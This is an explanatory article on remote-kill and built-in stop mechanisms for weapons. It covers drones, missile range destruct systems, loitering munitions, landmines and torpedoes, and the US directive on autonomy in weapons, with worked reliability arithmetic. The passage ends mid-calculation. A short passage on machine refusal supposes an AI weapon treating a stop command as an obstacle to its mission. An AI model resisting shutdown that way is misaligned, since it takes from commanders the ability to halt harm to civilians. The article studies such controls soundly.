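# Remote-kill mechanisms for autonomous weapons and soldiers, and the control of fallible agents

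## What it means to stop a weapon or a soldier from a distance

A remote-kill mechanism is any means a military force has to stop, disable or destroy its own weapon, unit or soldier from a distance. On 13 September 2009, US ground controllers lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan and repeatedly failed to regain control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). The drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a US fighter shot it down over a remote area in the north. There were no reports of civilian injuries, according to United States Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009).

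The Reaper's ordinary control link had failed, so it had to be stopped another way. Most of the difficulties with remote-kill mechanisms arise when a commander has given a task to a weapon or soldier out of reach, the task has begun to go wrong, and the usual way of giving orders may be part of the problem.

### Agents and departures

An agent is a person or machine that acts for a commander. Both the agent and whoever holds the switch that stops it can make mistakes. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a "command entity" as a human with authority over the system, and a "control entity" as either a human, called an "operator", or a piece of software. Either kind of entity can authorise a control entity to execute commands, and can later withdraw or transfer that authority. Software may therefore hold the switch,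 and the authority to use it can be transferred during a mission.

A departure is behaviour outside what the commanders intended. Scharre (2016) uses nearly the same standard in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, where an autonomous system has failed once it no longer behaves as its human operator intends. A weapon can therefore depart even when no part of it is broken, and a departure need not be wrong. If a commander orders a massacre of prisoners, a soldier who refuses to fire has departed, while the soldiers who carry it out have not. A remote-kill mechanism protects whatever its controllers intend.

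The departure that worries militaries most is the unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commanders did not mean to attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such American weapons, also counts collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department wants to keep the risk "acceptable", rather than zero, while the weapon still does its job, and it rejects the reading that the safest weapon is one that never fires. A stop mechanism can therefore fail by not stopping a weapon that departs from its commanders' intent or by stopping one that was doing what they wanted.

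### Four causes of departure

The directive lists many possible causes of weapon failure, including human error, coding mistakes, cyber-attack, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding the weapon false signals) and unforeseen situations. A 2018 US military safety briefing hosted by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) has a similar list for unmanned systems, with separate entries for loss of communications, mistaken target discrimination and enemy takeover. Four causes are worth distinguishing here, because a method of stopping an agent that works for one can be useless for another.

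A malfunction is a part or program that has stopped working. The agent doesn't resist, so almost any stop command will work, provided the broken part is not the one that receives it. This is the argument for giving the stop mechanism its own receiver and power supply. Engineers then have to ask whether every other copy has the same fault. Scharre warns that it might, and that large numbers of weapons could fail at the same time, in which case the right response is to ground the whole type.

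Misjudgement happens in a system that is working properly. One of Scharre's everyday examples is an alarm clock set to "p.m." instead of "a.m.", which works exactly as set while its owner oversleeps. Similarly, a weapon whose software classifies a bus as a troop carrier still has a working receiver, passes its self-tests, and will break off if an operator orders it to. But nothing on board detects the error, so somebody has to spot it from outside. Calling off the attack is then enough. Destroying the weapon wastes it and leaves the rest of the fleet prone to the same misjudgement.

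Enemies can cause departures by deceiving a weapon or capturing it. A weapon deceived by a decoy or a false navigation signal is still under its owner's command, and an abort followed by better information may correct the error. Capture is worse because, if the enemy controls the link, the owner's abort may never register. The owner will then want to make the weapon useless as fast as possible, even if that means destroying it. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, a 2015 commentary in Defense One, points out that autonomy makes capture easier in one respect. An enemy has to replicate the controls of a remotely piloted aircraft to steal it, but need only alter the high-level orders of a more autonomous one, which will then carry them out. None of this applies to a captured soldier, whom an army ordinarily tries to get back.

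Deliberate refusal means that the agent has received and understood the command but does not comply. Armies deal with it in soldiers through argument, relief from duty, arrest and court martial. It is the only cause for which the agent may be in the right, since orders can be unlawful. For machines, the closest hazard in the 2021 safety guide is "perverse instantiation", listed alongside an AI system "causing unintended harm to complete its mission". Such a system could treat a stop command as an obstacle to its mission, so the stop would have to work without the system's cooperation.

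Commanders will often not know which cause they face, because from a control room, a drone with a dead receiver looks much like one that an enemy has taken over. If the receiver is dead, the cautious response is to wait, try again, or let the drone fly home, but that is the wrong response if an enemy controls it.

### The five steps of a remote stop

When a person stops an agent from a distance, five things have to happen.

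1. Somebody detects the departure, from the weapon's own data, from other sensors or from a report on the ground.
2. Somebody with the authority to do so decides that it warrants a stop, and which kind.
3. A transmitter carries the command to the agent, usually by radio.
4. The agent authenticates the command, that is, checks that it comes from someone entitled to give it.
5. The command takes effect: the missile turns away, the engine cuts out, the soldier ceases fire.

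Accounts of "kill switches" tend to focus on the button, which belongs to the second and third steps. Scharre attributes much of the delay to an earlier step, in which a person has to understand that a system is performing inappropriately and work out what to do. Defense One notes that a software kill switch helps only if the communications link still functions and the weapon still responds to software commands. Authentication is harder because control can pass between operators. If a commander has just transferred control, the weapon has to accept the new operator's stop command, but designers must decide whether it should still accept the old operator's, and either choice carries risks.

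The agent has to pass every step, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that each step works 95% of the time and that failures are independent of one another. The whole chain then works

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

or about 77% of the time, and fails in nearly one case out of four. Getting the chain as a whole up to 95% would take about 99% at every step. Nor can four excellent steps make up for a poor one. With four steps at 99% and an operator who notices only half of all departures, the total is about 48%. (The 95% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real system.)

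The assumption that the steps fail independently is doubtful. A jammer that blocks the data coming from a weapon probably also blocks the stop command going to it, so detection and transmission fail together. This overlap helps a single chain a little. Five steps that each work 95% of the time give a total somewhere between 75% and 95%, depending on how the failures coincide. The overlap hurts backups much more. Two stop mechanisms that each work 77% of the time would together work about 95% of the time if they failed independently, but if both rely on the same radio link, the second adds nothing when that link is down.

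A stop can also pass all five steps but come too late. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a human operator corrects it. It depends on how hazardous the task is in its environment and how long the correction takes. A chain fast enough to stop a drone drifting towards a border could be too slow for a gun that is already firing.

### What sets the mechanism off, and what it does

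Some mechanisms don't need a person at the moment of use. A timer, a sensor or the loss of the control signal can trigger them instead. Each of these options removes some of the five steps but has a drawback.

| Trigger | Examples | What it avoids | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | An operator's abort; command destruct, a radio-triggered system that destroys a missile or aircraft in flight or ends its thrust | Nothing: all five steps apply | Any step can fail |
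| A timer | Self-destruct after a set period, as in some landmines; self-deactivation when a battery runs flat | Detection, decision and transmission during the mission | It acts whether or not anything is wrong, and does nothing before it is due |
| A sensor | Breaking off an attack on leaving a set area | Radio and human attention | The sensor errs, or an enemy fools it |
| Loss of signal | Lost-link behaviour, such as circling, flying home or holding fire | The need for a working link | A jammer or a hillside sets it off |

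US policy has combined several ways of stopping a weapon. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to select no new targets after losing communications. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the period and area its commanders intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. It also calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that show unintended behaviour.

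Mechanisms also differ in what they do to the agent. An abort calls off the attack and leaves everything else intact. Disabling makes the agent unable to act, perhaps permanently. An override takes over its actions without destroying it, and destruction is irreversible. The milder effects do less harm when the stop turns out to be a mistake, but they depend more on the agent and the link working. An override needs a connection that stays up for as long as the operator is steering, while a destruct command has to get through only once. Falling wreckage is a further hazard of destruction, though the Reaper came down in a remote area. For a soldier, an abort is an order to cease fire, while the other three would need some device in the soldier's equipment or body.

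### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

How much the five steps matter depends on what a weapon does when it receives no signal. The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon ("operator-supervised" in the directive) is an autonomous weapon whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". People in the field often call semi-autonomous operation "human in the loop" and supervised operation "human on the loop". Scharre reserves "fully autonomous", or "out of the loop", for systems that nobody can supervise and interrupt in time, which is narrower than the official sense of "autonomous".

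In Scharre's account, a semi-autonomous system performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. If the link breaks or the operator looks away, it sits idle. A supervised system carries on unless somebody intervenes, so it keeps firing if the link breaks. The five-step chain is therefore the main safeguard on a supervised weapon, and its odds of working are well below perfect.

An important exception is "fire and forget" munitions that lock on to a target after launch. The department also classes these as semi-autonomous, on the ground that tactics and procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. Nobody approves anything after launch, and there may be no way to call the munition back. A weapon can therefore count as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even if nobody can stop it once it is launched.

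By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised mode, such as Aegis on ships and Patriot on land, according to Defense One. When a US Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots, its operators had physical access to it and could disable it to prevent further losses. They would have needed a remote stop if the weapon had been out of reach. Some weapons have no supervisor. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) cites the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, as arguably one example. A newer case is the Russian V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025. It can reportedly find and attack targets where radio control is impossible.

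The same hardware can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone from the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself and is marketed with an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. A force could drop that rule without modifying the drone, and a stop mechanism that had been a backup would immediately become the main protection.

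American doctrine appears to be moving in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes targeting guidance revised that April. The guidance anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The definitions may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

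### Where the views divide

Some people hold that operators must be able to stop any weapon they send out. Others would rather build the limit into the weapon, with a timer or a boundary that needs no radio or alert operator. Sceptics think a stop comes too late to prevent the harm, and some military planners think its disadvantages in combat outweigh its benefits. They disagree about whether the stop command will arrive, whether a person can notice that something has gone wrong and act in time, who else could use the switch, whether a machine that pursues goals would let people stop it, and whether a force may apply such a mechanism to a human soldier at all.

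## The view that operators must be able to stop any weapon

The most demanding view of remote-kill mechanisms is that a force should not send out a weapon unless somebody can call it off. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) came close to this in 2021, when it urged states to require "timely intervention and deactivation" for autonomous weapons. People who hold this view argue that a person must be able to stop a weapon even if it has passed every test, because testers can't foresee every battlefield and some faults will first show up in combat.

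Suppose a weapon goes through 300 realistic trials without attacking anything it shouldn't. A weapon that erred in 1% of its uses would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The trials therefore rule out error rates above roughly 1%, at the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A force that used the weapon 5,000 times might still have 50 unintended engagements. The 1% limit also assumes that the trials resemble combat, but an enemy will look for conditions that the testers never tried.

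The US Department of Defense partly concedes the point in its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" and continued monitoring once a weapon is in service. Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered only in operations. But reprogramming protects later missions, so somebody still has to stop a weapon that is already heading for the wrong target.

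An operator can also use a stop command without knowing what has gone wrong, whereas a rule written into the software helps only with problems its designers thought of. If a munition is diving towards a bus, an operator who sees it can call it off whether the cause is a coding error, a decoy or an odd paint scheme.

Another argument concerns responsibility. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. Supporters of a universal stop can reply that this responsibility means little if the operator can only watch. They also want the requirement settled early. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is deployed, and proposes that Congress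 require certification before the military awards a contract.

This argument matters little unless a dependable stop can be built. Engineers have built several kinds, and the most thoroughly developed comes from missile testing.

### Command destruct on missile ranges

A missile on a test flight can veer towards a town within seconds, so test ranges fit it with a command destruct system. The onboard equipment is largely separate from the rest of the missile and should still work if the guidance computer or main power supply fails. It typically has two receivers, each with its own battery and its own line to the explosive charges, so either can set off the charges if the other fails.

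A ground transmitter sends a strong radio signal on a reserved frequency. The receivers respond only to particular combinations of tones, and the more secure types accept only a coded message that the range loaded before the flight. The officer in charge normally sends two commands. The first arms the system and, on many liquid-fuelled rockets, shuts down the engines. The second fires the charges, which cut open the motor casing or the fuel tanks. Requiring two commands makes it much less likely that a stray signal will destroy a working missile.

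The wreckage still has to land somewhere. What the officer controls is where, by ending the thrust before the missile can carry its debris any further. The officer therefore watches the missile's "instantaneous impact point", the place where it would hit the ground if its thrust stopped at that moment. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the distance to that point is

d = v_h × (v_v + √(v_v² + 2gh)) / g

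where v_h and v_v are the horizontal and upward speeds, h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile 20 km up, moving at 1,000 m/s both horizontally and upwards, would fall for about 222 seconds and land about 222 km downrange.

Before the flight, safety analysts draw impact-limit lines around the areas that debris must not reach. They draw destruct lines inside these, and the officer ends the flight if the impact point crosses one. The gap between the two sets of lines allows for wind, the scatter of the fragments and, above all, delay. If the missile in the example accelerates horizontally at 30 m/s² and the officer and equipment together take three seconds, the impact point moves another 20 km or so before the charges fire. The missile itself covers only about 3 km in that time, so a destruct line based on its own position would end the flight far too late.

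The range also needs a rule for when it loses track of a missile. Analysts work out in advance how soon a missile could endanger a protected area from each point in its flight. If tracking fails and that time runs out, the officer destroys the missile, even though it may be flying normally.

US federal rules for commercial launches require a high-grade system to have a design reliability of 0.999, with 95% confidence, for the onboard equipment and the same for the ground equipment. Both have to work, so their combined reliability is about 0.998. Demonstrating 0.999 at that confidence by blowing up rockets would take about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, so engineers rely on component tests, analysis and duplication instead. Two independent receiver chains that each work 97% of the time will both fail in only 0.09% of cases (0.03 × 0.03), which is why ranges care so much about separate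 batteries and wiring.

The system has worked in an emergency. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, its two solid-fuel boosters flew on out of control, and the range safety officer destroyed them by radio about 110 seconds after launch.

This is good evidence that a remote stop can be made very reliable, but conditions on a range are unusually favourable. The correct flight path is known in advance, so a departure from it is easy to see on a map. The flight lasts minutes, nobody is jamming the signal, and the safety officer has no other job. A weapon attacking the wrong lorry may follow the same sort of path as one attacking the right lorry. Armed forces also commonly leave command destruct off the missiles they field, partly because an enemy might learn to use it.

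### Waving off a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Several types let an operator call off the dive, which is known as a wave-off. They include the Switchblade, from the US company AeroVironment, and the Israeli Harop. The Harop is related to the Harpy, which attacks radars, but adds a camera and an operator who can abort the attack. Supporters of a universal stop can cite the Harop because its makers added a means of recall to a family of weapons that had lacked one.

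In a typical attack, the munition sends video to the operator, who marks a target on the screen. The munition then tracks the target on its own and dives. If a child walks into the picture, the operator presses the wave-off control, which sends the command by radio. The autopilot drops the target, pulls out of the dive and climbs back to a circling height. Until the battery runs out, the operator can choose another target, or the same one once the child has gone. An operator who aborts an attack by mistake therefore loses much less with a wave-off than with command destruct, which destroys the munition.

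How late can the command come? Take a munition diving at 45 degrees and 45 m/s (about 100 mph), with half a second of delay in the link and the controls. It drops 16 m during the delay. If it can then turn at three times the acceleration of gravity, it needs another 20 m of height to level out. That makes 36 m, which it would otherwise cover in about 1.1 seconds, so a command sent later than that doesn't save anyone. A munition diving at 100 m/s with the same turning ability would need about 1.9 seconds. (The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the operator's reaction time.)

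Air forces do something similar with laser-guided bombs, which home in on a spot of laser light. If civilians appear after release, the crew can move the spot to open ground. If the bomb has enough height left to turn, it will follow the spot and explode where it does less harm.

### Emergency stops on ground robots

Command destruct and wave-off work only if a signal arrives, whereas a wireless emergency stop usually lets a ground robot move only while it keeps receiving a signal. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, required a wireless stop on the driverless vehicles in its 2005 desert race, with separate settings to pause a vehicle and to disable it.

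Designs vary, but the principle is easy to apply to an armed robot. The operator's handset sends a short coded message several times a second. A receiver on the robot, separate from the main computer, holds an electrical switch closed as long as valid messages arrive. Power for the wheels and the gun's firing mechanism runs through that switch. When the operator presses the stop button, the messages cease and the switch opens, cutting power to both, and springs clamp the brakes on. Because the switch cuts the power directly, it works even if the robot's software has crashed. The robot should stay stopped until somebody deliberately restarts it.

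The designer has to choose how many missing messages will trigger a stop. Suppose the handset sends ten a second and the switch opens after five in a row are lost. The stop then takes half a second, during which a gun firing 600 rounds a minute fires five more shots. If one message in ten is lost at random, the robot will halt needlessly about once every three hours. Waiting for ten lost messages makes these false stops extremely rare, but the gun then fires ten more shots instead of five. Real radio losses come in clumps, for example when the robot drives behind a wall, so false stops would be more frequent in practice.

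Cutting the power suits a ground robot because a stationary robot whose gun can't fire is fairly safe for bystanders. Cutting an aircraft's power would make it crash. The technology for stopping weapons exists, but each type of weapon needs its own version, so a requirement that covers "any weapon" has to allow stopping to mean very different things.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The legal basis for this view is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten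 rules that bind states whatever treaties they have joined, includes a similar duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

The duty does not require every weapon to have a recall button, because it falls on people, who cannot be obliged to do the impossible. A gunner cannot recall a shell, for example, and lawyers do not treat artillery as unlawful for that reason.

Supporters of a universal stop can answer that a shell is in the air for a minute or so, while an autonomous munition may search for hours. If a civilian vehicle resembling the target enters the area once every ten hours on average, the chance of one arriving is about 0.2% during a one-minute flight and about 45% during a six-hour search. The commander's judgement is equally sound at launch in both cases, but there is far more time for it to become outdated during the search.

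Article 57 also requires attackers, before launch, to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. A commander who sends an unrecallable munition into a town when a recallable one was available and would have sufficed could breach that duty, even if nothing about the attack later "becomes apparent" to anyone. Using the same munition over an empty stretch of sea would be much easier to justify.

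The weapon's own software might cancel an attack when it detects a red cross or loses its target. It is harder to see how it would assess whether civilian harm is excessive, since that means comparing the harm with a military advantage that depends on the commander's wider plans. If the duty to cancel begins only when a person learns of a reason to do so, a force could avoid it by not watching, which is a worrying loophole. The separate duty to do everything feasible to verify targets narrows the loophole, but it applies mainly to people planning or deciding on an attack, and a long autonomous search may begin well after they have finished.

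An operator's ability to intervene doesn't determine whether they are at fault either. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia as a passenger train was arriving. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the weapons officer had seen the train less than a second before the first bomb struck. The crew then released a second bomb, which also hit the train. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal recommended no investigation, though its members disagreed about whether the second attack had been reckless.

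Article 57 therefore supports a remote stop most strongly for weapons that operate for a long time near civilians, where an alternative that can be recalled exists, but it doesn't support requiring one for every weapon.

### What the 2023 directive requires

The US Department of Defense treats operator-supervised weapons as only one type of autonomous weapon, and only their definition requires that operators be able to end an engagement. Its directive therefore requires less than it first appears to when compared with the treaty. The text also doesn't support the Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS, who said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

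The passage closest to a universal stop calls for an ability to disengage or deactivate misbehaving AI systems. It belongs to the "governable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. The principle does not specify whether a person or another piece of software must disengage the system. It also applies only to AI, so it would not cover an autonomous weapon that runs on simpler, fixed rules. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a defence official acknowledged, when the directive came out, that not every autonomous weapon uses AI.

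A broader rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires a weapon to end an engagement it can't complete as intended, or to get more input from an operator. But a weapon can end an engagement without a radio link, so it could comply even if no one could reach it. The rule also seems to rely on the weapon detecting that something has gone wrong, which it won't do if it misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier inside the right area and at the right time.

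Operators must also have "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating system functions, and the controls must give them transparent feedback on the weapon's status. These demands are sensible, but even a clear procedure depends on a working connection to the weapon. An operator could have excellent instructions for switching off a munition while it is on the launcher, but none that work after launch.

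The directive does give developers of some defensive weapons a reason to let an operator stop the weapon, because doing so can spare them a senior review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed unmanned vehicles, and fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The design rules still apply after a waiver, but the three officials don't check that the weapon meets them.

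The 2023 version has no equivalent of the 2012 rule against selecting new targets after losing contact, although degraded communications have been a listed cause of failure since 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. A weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous under the definitions, so it would probably need senior review, but it is no longer directly prohibited. The general rule on terminating engagements still applies, so a weapon that needs an operator's input and can't get it would have to break off.

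The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance and cyber capabilities. Excluding mines is a problem for anyone who cites the directive as a universal standard, because a mine harms whoever sets it off, long after the person who laid it has gone. Other rules cover mines, largely by requiring some of them to destroy or deactivate themselves.

The directive also sets no response time or reliability figure for stopping a weapon. Operators of supervised weapons must be able to step in before damage becomes "unacceptable", and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. There is a case for this flexibility, since a gun that shoots down missiles and a slow underwater drone could hardly share one deadline. Still, makers of autonomous weapons learn from the directive only that operators should be able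 to stop a weapon, without a numerical target like the 0.999 reliability that rocket builders aim for.

Outsiders have trouble finding out how well the policy works. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss its review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, later surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but a stop command is of little use if nobody is monitoring the system to know when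 to send it.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump's June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon until 3 September to make the update. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version or what it would require on deactivation. The memorandum gives some indication, since it requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action "as needed". Switching a weapon off would count as corrective action, but so would retraining it after the mission.

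The memorandum mentions disabling AI systems only as a danger. Under it, no company or adversary may be able to disable a system that American forces depend on, or to change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. This would still allow a stop command that only the military controls, but it suggests the White House was at least as worried about the wrong people switching a system off as about nobody being able to. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some details may stay secret.

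Reactions to the order have been mixed. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the department would change policy without thinking through the consequences, and wrote to the defense secretary to ask what the update would include. Michael Horowitz, whose job was to update the directive under President Biden, was less concerned. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and said the existing version was written to adapt to new technology. But he thought Congress could help by requiring in law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

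A revision could also change what operators must be able to stop. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. If the software has sent 50 drones after the wrong targets, calling them back one at a time is a poor remedy. Halting the software may do nothing about the drones already on their way, so an adequate stop would have to reach both.

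Members of Congress have also proposed changes. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a July bill that would write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving them. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define that phrase. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains that the House version instructs the Pentagon to update the directive but is less detailed. The House version would extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants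 Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The defence bill had still not passed in mid-November, and its prospects were uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Abroad, a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and diplomats have been working on a draft international text. For now, the American commitment to being able to deactivate a misbehaving weapon rests mainly on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

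## The view that the limit should be built into the weapon

A stop command needs a working radio link and somebody alive to send it, and an enemy will try to cut the link and kill the sender. Some people therefore want the limit built into the weapon. A mine designed to expire after two weeks will do so even if the enemy is jamming every frequency and the soldiers who laid it are dead, and nobody has to notice that anything is wrong. States wrote this idea into a treaty in 1907, when hardly any weapon could receive a command after launch.

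### The Hague rules of 1907

Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking civilian ships after the fighting had ended. Hague Convention VIII was a response to this danger. Its first article, in the text on the website of the US State Department's Office of the Historian, bans:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them ceases to control them
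- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target

Simple machinery can detect each of these conditions. A clock can count the hour. In an anchored mine, the pull of the mooring cable can hold a switch closed. If the cable snaps, the switch opens and disconnects the detonator. A valve can flood a torpedo at the end of its run and sink it. The one-hour rule treats the loss of control as reason enough to make a weapon safe, an idea that remains in the lost-link behaviour of some modern drones.

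The convention was much weaker on mines that stayed anchored. The parties promised only to "do their utmost" to make these harmless "within a limited time", without saying how long. Countries whose mines didn't meet the standard had to convert them "as soon as possible". The rules also applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined the convention, so one that hadn't joined was enough to free the others from them. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a Naval War College article, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It has still influenced the customary law on sea mines. Its wording covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that react to a ship's noise or magnetic field.

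### USS *Tang* and the circling torpedo

The Hague rule on torpedoes applies only after a torpedo has missed. It doesn't cover one that turns round on the way to its target. On 24 October 1944, such a torpedo sank the American submarine that had fired it.

USS *Tang* had been attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait. With two torpedoes left and a crippled transport to sink, the submarine drew away, and the crew spent about an hour checking both weapons. They inspected the gyroscopes and saw that the steering moved freely, according to the US Navy's damage report, available as ibiblio's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*. The first torpedo ran straight. The second turned left as soon as it was out of the tube and kept turning. The captain, Richard O'Kane, called for emergency speed to get clear, but the torpedo hit near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. Nine men survived, all as prisoners.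 *Tang* had fired 24 torpedoes on that patrol and hit enemy ships with 22 of them, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)*.

The torpedo did have a built-in limit. A small propeller, turned by the water as the torpedo moved, armed the warhead only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds at 29 knots. This protected the submarine from an explosion just outside the tube. But the torpedo came back after about 20 seconds, having run about 330 yards, so the warhead had been live for some eight seconds. On these figures, an arming distance of 400 yards would probably have saved the submarine. The warhead would still have armed in time for every other shot *Tang* took that night, since the closest was at about 600 yards.

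A circling torpedo probably sank another American submarine, *Tullibee*, in March 1944. The older Mark 14 torpedo also tended to circle, and the Navy never completely cured the fault, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. The specification for the post-war Mark 35 included a device to prevent circling because of the wartime accidents, according to NavWeaps.

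Bradley (1999), in *Submiss*, describes a device of this kind on the later Mark 37 that shut down the motor if the torpedo turned more than about 170 degrees. Shutting down the motor works for a jammed rudder and many other steering faults, so the device doesn't have to diagnose the problem. Submarine crews also found that if a torpedo started by accident in its tube, they could turn the submarine around to make the device switch the torpedo off.

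The anti-circling device failed to shut down a torpedo aboard USS *Abraham Lincoln* in 1961, as the submarine's former weapons officer recalls in an article for the Naval Submarine League. During a routine test, somebody plugged in a cable upside down and activated the battery of a Mark 37 in its storage rack. The propellers broke their locks, the motor raced, and the battery began to heat up inches from the warhead. The crew turned the submarine to trigger the device. It was in working order, but it relied on a gyroscope that is free only when a torpedo has started normally. The gyroscope was still locked and couldn't register the turn. The crew moved it with a hand crank on the test equipment, which tripped the switch and cut the motor, and then fired the torpedo into the Norwegian Sea.

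Homing torpedoes needed further limits because they steer towards any noise they detect. Allied aircraft used one, the Mark 24, against German submarines from May 1943. Its homing switched off above a depth of about 40 feet so that it wouldn't chase surface ships, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*. The Mark 27, a version launched from submarines, had a floor instead of a ceiling, to protect the submarine that launched it. The ceiling also stopped the Mark 24 from attacking submarines on the surface, but the torpedo still sank 37 submarines. Allied aircraft also held back homing torpedoes when working alongside surface ships that were hunting submarines. Even so, one torpedo chased the British carrier HMS *Biter*.

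### Mines that destroy themselves

Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on landmines under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has the most exact rules on built-in limits. It is strictest about "remotely-delivered" mines, which the text in Georgetown University's *Amended Protocol II* defines as those that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. (Mines that a land-based launcher throws less than 500 metres don't count, provided they meet the protocol's other rules.) Soldiers can't easily fence off or map mines scattered this way, so the mines need built-in ways to become harmless. They must have both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation mechanism, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

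In a typical design, a battery powers both the fuse and a clock. When the clock runs out, the mine blows itself up. If the clock fails, the battery eventually goes flat, and the fuse can no longer fire. For remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, the protocol's technical annex allows at most 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 to still function as mines after 120 days. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such devices only as far as is feasible.

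Suppose an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines that only just meet the standard. After 30 days, 9,000 have blown themselves up and 1,000 remain. After 120 days, no more than 10 of those may still work. If the back-up fails with probability q, independently of the self-destruct mechanism, then

0.10 × q ≤ 0.001, so q ≤ 0.01

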